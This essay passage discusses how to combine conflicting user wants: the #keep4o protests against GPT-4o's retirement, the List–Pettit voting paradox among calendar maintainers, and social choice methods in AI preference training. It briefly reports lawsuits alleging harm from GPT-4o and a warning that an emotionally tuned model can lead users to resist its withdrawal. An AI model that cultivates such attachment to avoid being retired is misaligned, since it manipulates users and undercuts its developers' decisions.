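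Protests grew again after the announcement. Entrepreneur reported that over 21,000 people signed a petition against the retirement. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. If every account belonged to a different GPT-4o user, they would make up between 1 and 6 per cent of the daily users in the two estimates.

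Wu used the language model GPT-4o mini to sort the posts by the reasons and demands they contained. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an established relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent replacement. Fewer posts asked only for access than made only other demands, such as for OpenAI to explain its decisions or stop altering the model's behaviour. The campaign therefore contained several demands, although it was named after one. These results are provisional because Wu has compared GPT-4o mini's coding of reasons with a human's on only 200 posts, with moderate agreement, and has not yet tested its coding of demands.

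On one reading, the protests served their purpose by revealing a loss that a vote would have hidden. Most ChatGPT users may hardly have noticed the change, while a small group lost something it valued greatly. OpenAI's decision to restore the model then looks like a sensible response to strength of feeling, and the later retirement looks like a failure to keep listening once the group was small enough.

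The other reading is that a few hundred vocal accounts won a reprieve for a product that was harming people who did not post. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* reports that company officials dropped GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. According to Sherwood News, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits alleging harm from ChatGPT, at least some of them connected with GPT-4o. The people harmed also had much at stake, but their interests appeared in court filings rather than in hashtag posts. The model's design may also have produced some of the protesters' attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to resist its withdrawal, and suggests that attachment theories could explain the protests as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost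 capability.

That argument has limits, because someone who grieves for a companion has lost something even if its replacement does equally well on every test, and the users who complained about their work were describing a practical loss. But the protesters' strong feelings don't prove that retiring GPT-4o was wrong. If 0.1 per cent of users relied on it, there were 999 other users for each of them. The retirement would increase total benefit if each of the 999 gained more than about a thousandth of what the one lost, for example because OpenAI could concentrate on improving newer models. The posts are good evidence that some people cared a great deal and why, but they don't measure the loss or the gain, so they are weak evidence about whether OpenAI should have kept the model.

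### Three maintainers who contradict themselves together

Combining views can fail even when everyone votes honestly and the record is complete. Suppose three maintainers of the calendar vote on linked questions over several months, and the tracker records each majority decision.

| Question | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the invitees rely on the London hour? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
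| Must the calendar keep any hour that invitees rely on? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must the calendar keep the London hour? | Yes | No | No | No |

Each maintainer's views are consistent. Ben thinks that people rely on the hour but that this creates no duty, and Chloe accepts the duty but thinks nobody relies on the hour. As a group, however, the maintainers have accepted two premises and rejected the conclusion that follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can guarantee consistent answers to linked questions like these if it allows any consistent set of individual views, counts everyone equally and decides every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

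A coding agent that finds these three decisions may assume that somebody made a mistake or changed their mind. Trusting the latest decision would be arbitrary, because the result would depend on the order in which the questions came up. The agent could derive the rule from the first two votes, which keeps meetings at ten in London, or follow the third vote and let them move. The maintainers never chose between these methods. Knowing how each person voted would explain the contradiction, but trackers usually record only the outcome.

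A team that notices the contradiction can discuss it and adopt a consistent plan, but if the team never noticed it, the record contains no such plan to recover.

### Voting theory in AI alignment

*Social choice theory* is the study of rules for combining individual preferences or judgements into a collective decision. Some AI researchers want to use it explicitly when they train models, since training already combines people's preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule. If so, developers can examine the known faults of the rule their method uses and look for one whose faults they can accept. The Borda count, for example, can fail to pick an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes.

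Siththaranjan and colleagues propose the more modest step of detecting disagreement before deciding how to resolve it. Their method estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tried it on data in which some people had judged chatbot replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The model was not given the standard behind each judgement. The replies themselves explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, a sign that the combined data mixed different standards.

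The method can then judge each reply by the low end of its range, which penalises replies that do very badly by one of the standards. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard model rated the harmful reply higher than the safe one for 25 per cent of the prompts, and the best cautious version did so for 13 per cent. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

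A similar method could show the calendar company that its users disagree about time zones, but caution would not necessarily identify a fair rule. A cautious choice would favour options that no group hates, and every rule proposed so far for the calendar upsets somebody. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving more weight to extreme views would help the students who need the Pell Grant, but that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

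Dai and Fleisig (2024) question the comparison with elections, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. Voters choose from a short list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can give an enormous range of answers, and the model changes while people are still judging it. The objection also applies to specifications. Somebody has to write the three time-zone rules before anyone can vote on them, and the delayed rule in the earlier example shows how much power that gives the writer. Voting theory also can't determine who should have a vote. Even a perfect rule for combining users' answers would leave out the interpreter, who has no account.

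These objections are easy to forget when a project calls its output "what users want". But they aren't reasons to prefer the present practice, in which a training method or a maintainer combines people's wants by an unstated rule.

### Weights, settings, discussion and consent

Organisations have several ways to deal with conflicting wants, and each suits a different kind of conflict.

Weighting can correct for groups that complain too little, and it can also favour people with more at stake, but then somebody has to measure the stakes. Asking how many meetings a person missed is safer than asking her to rate her annoyance from one to ten, since people use such scales differently and can exaggerate.

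Bug voting is an older way to measure how strongly users feel. *Bug Tracking Systems as Public Spheres* describes a typical scheme, in which each registered user gets the same number of points and can put several on one bug, up to a limit. Anyone who puts many points on one bug has fewer left for others. But Mozilla's quality advocate, Asa Dotzler, wrote in 2002 that votes were not the deciding factor in what the project fixed. He objected that people used too many votes on feature requests, that those who filed reports were a tiny and probably unrepresentative share of users, and that nobody could vote against a feature. A KDE developer also complained about users who recruited others to vote for their favourite bugs. Under such a scheme, the forty people who want the calendar changed could put their points on it, and the consultant would have no way to vote against the change.

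Settings let a specification accommodate conflicting wants without choosing one over the others. The Linux developers did something similar in the dispute over restartable sequences, when they kept the old behaviour for programs that relied on it and offered a faster version to the rest. Somebody then has to maintain and test both. Settings work best when one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else, as with the tone of a chatbot, though the complaints about GPT-4o's replacements suggest that even there they may not give people what they valued. A shared meeting can't start at ten for the organiser and five hours earlier for her colleagues. The company could let organisers choose a rule for each meeting, but the invitees would still have to accept the choice, and most organisers would probably never change the default.

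Discussion can help when people disagree because they know different things. But few of the contentious reports Ko and Chilana studied involved real deliberation, and important points were lost among hundreds of comments. They also found that measurable questions led to agreement, which suggests beginning a discussion with those. If the company first established how many people missed meetings under the present rule, Chloe might change her mind about whether anyone relies on the London hour, and the three maintainers would no longer contradict each other. These facts would not change Ben's mind, because he disagrees about what the company owes its users.

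The last remedy is to show the reconstructed specification to the people it would affect before building it. They can correct misinterpretations and object to how the company weighed their interests. The draft therefore has to say who would be worse off. For example, a draft that says "Recurring meetings stay in the time zone where the organiser created them" should also explain that a travelling organiser's ten o'clock call may move to five in the morning.

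The company should also show the draft to people who never complained. Requiring unanimous approval would be too strict, because any one person could block a change and keep the present rule in place. But some conflicts may turn out to be smaller than they looked. The consultant may need only her one client call to follow her, and if the client agrees, a setting for that meeting would affect nobody else. The interpreter may ask only for a warning when a booking moves, which the company could provide under any of the rules.
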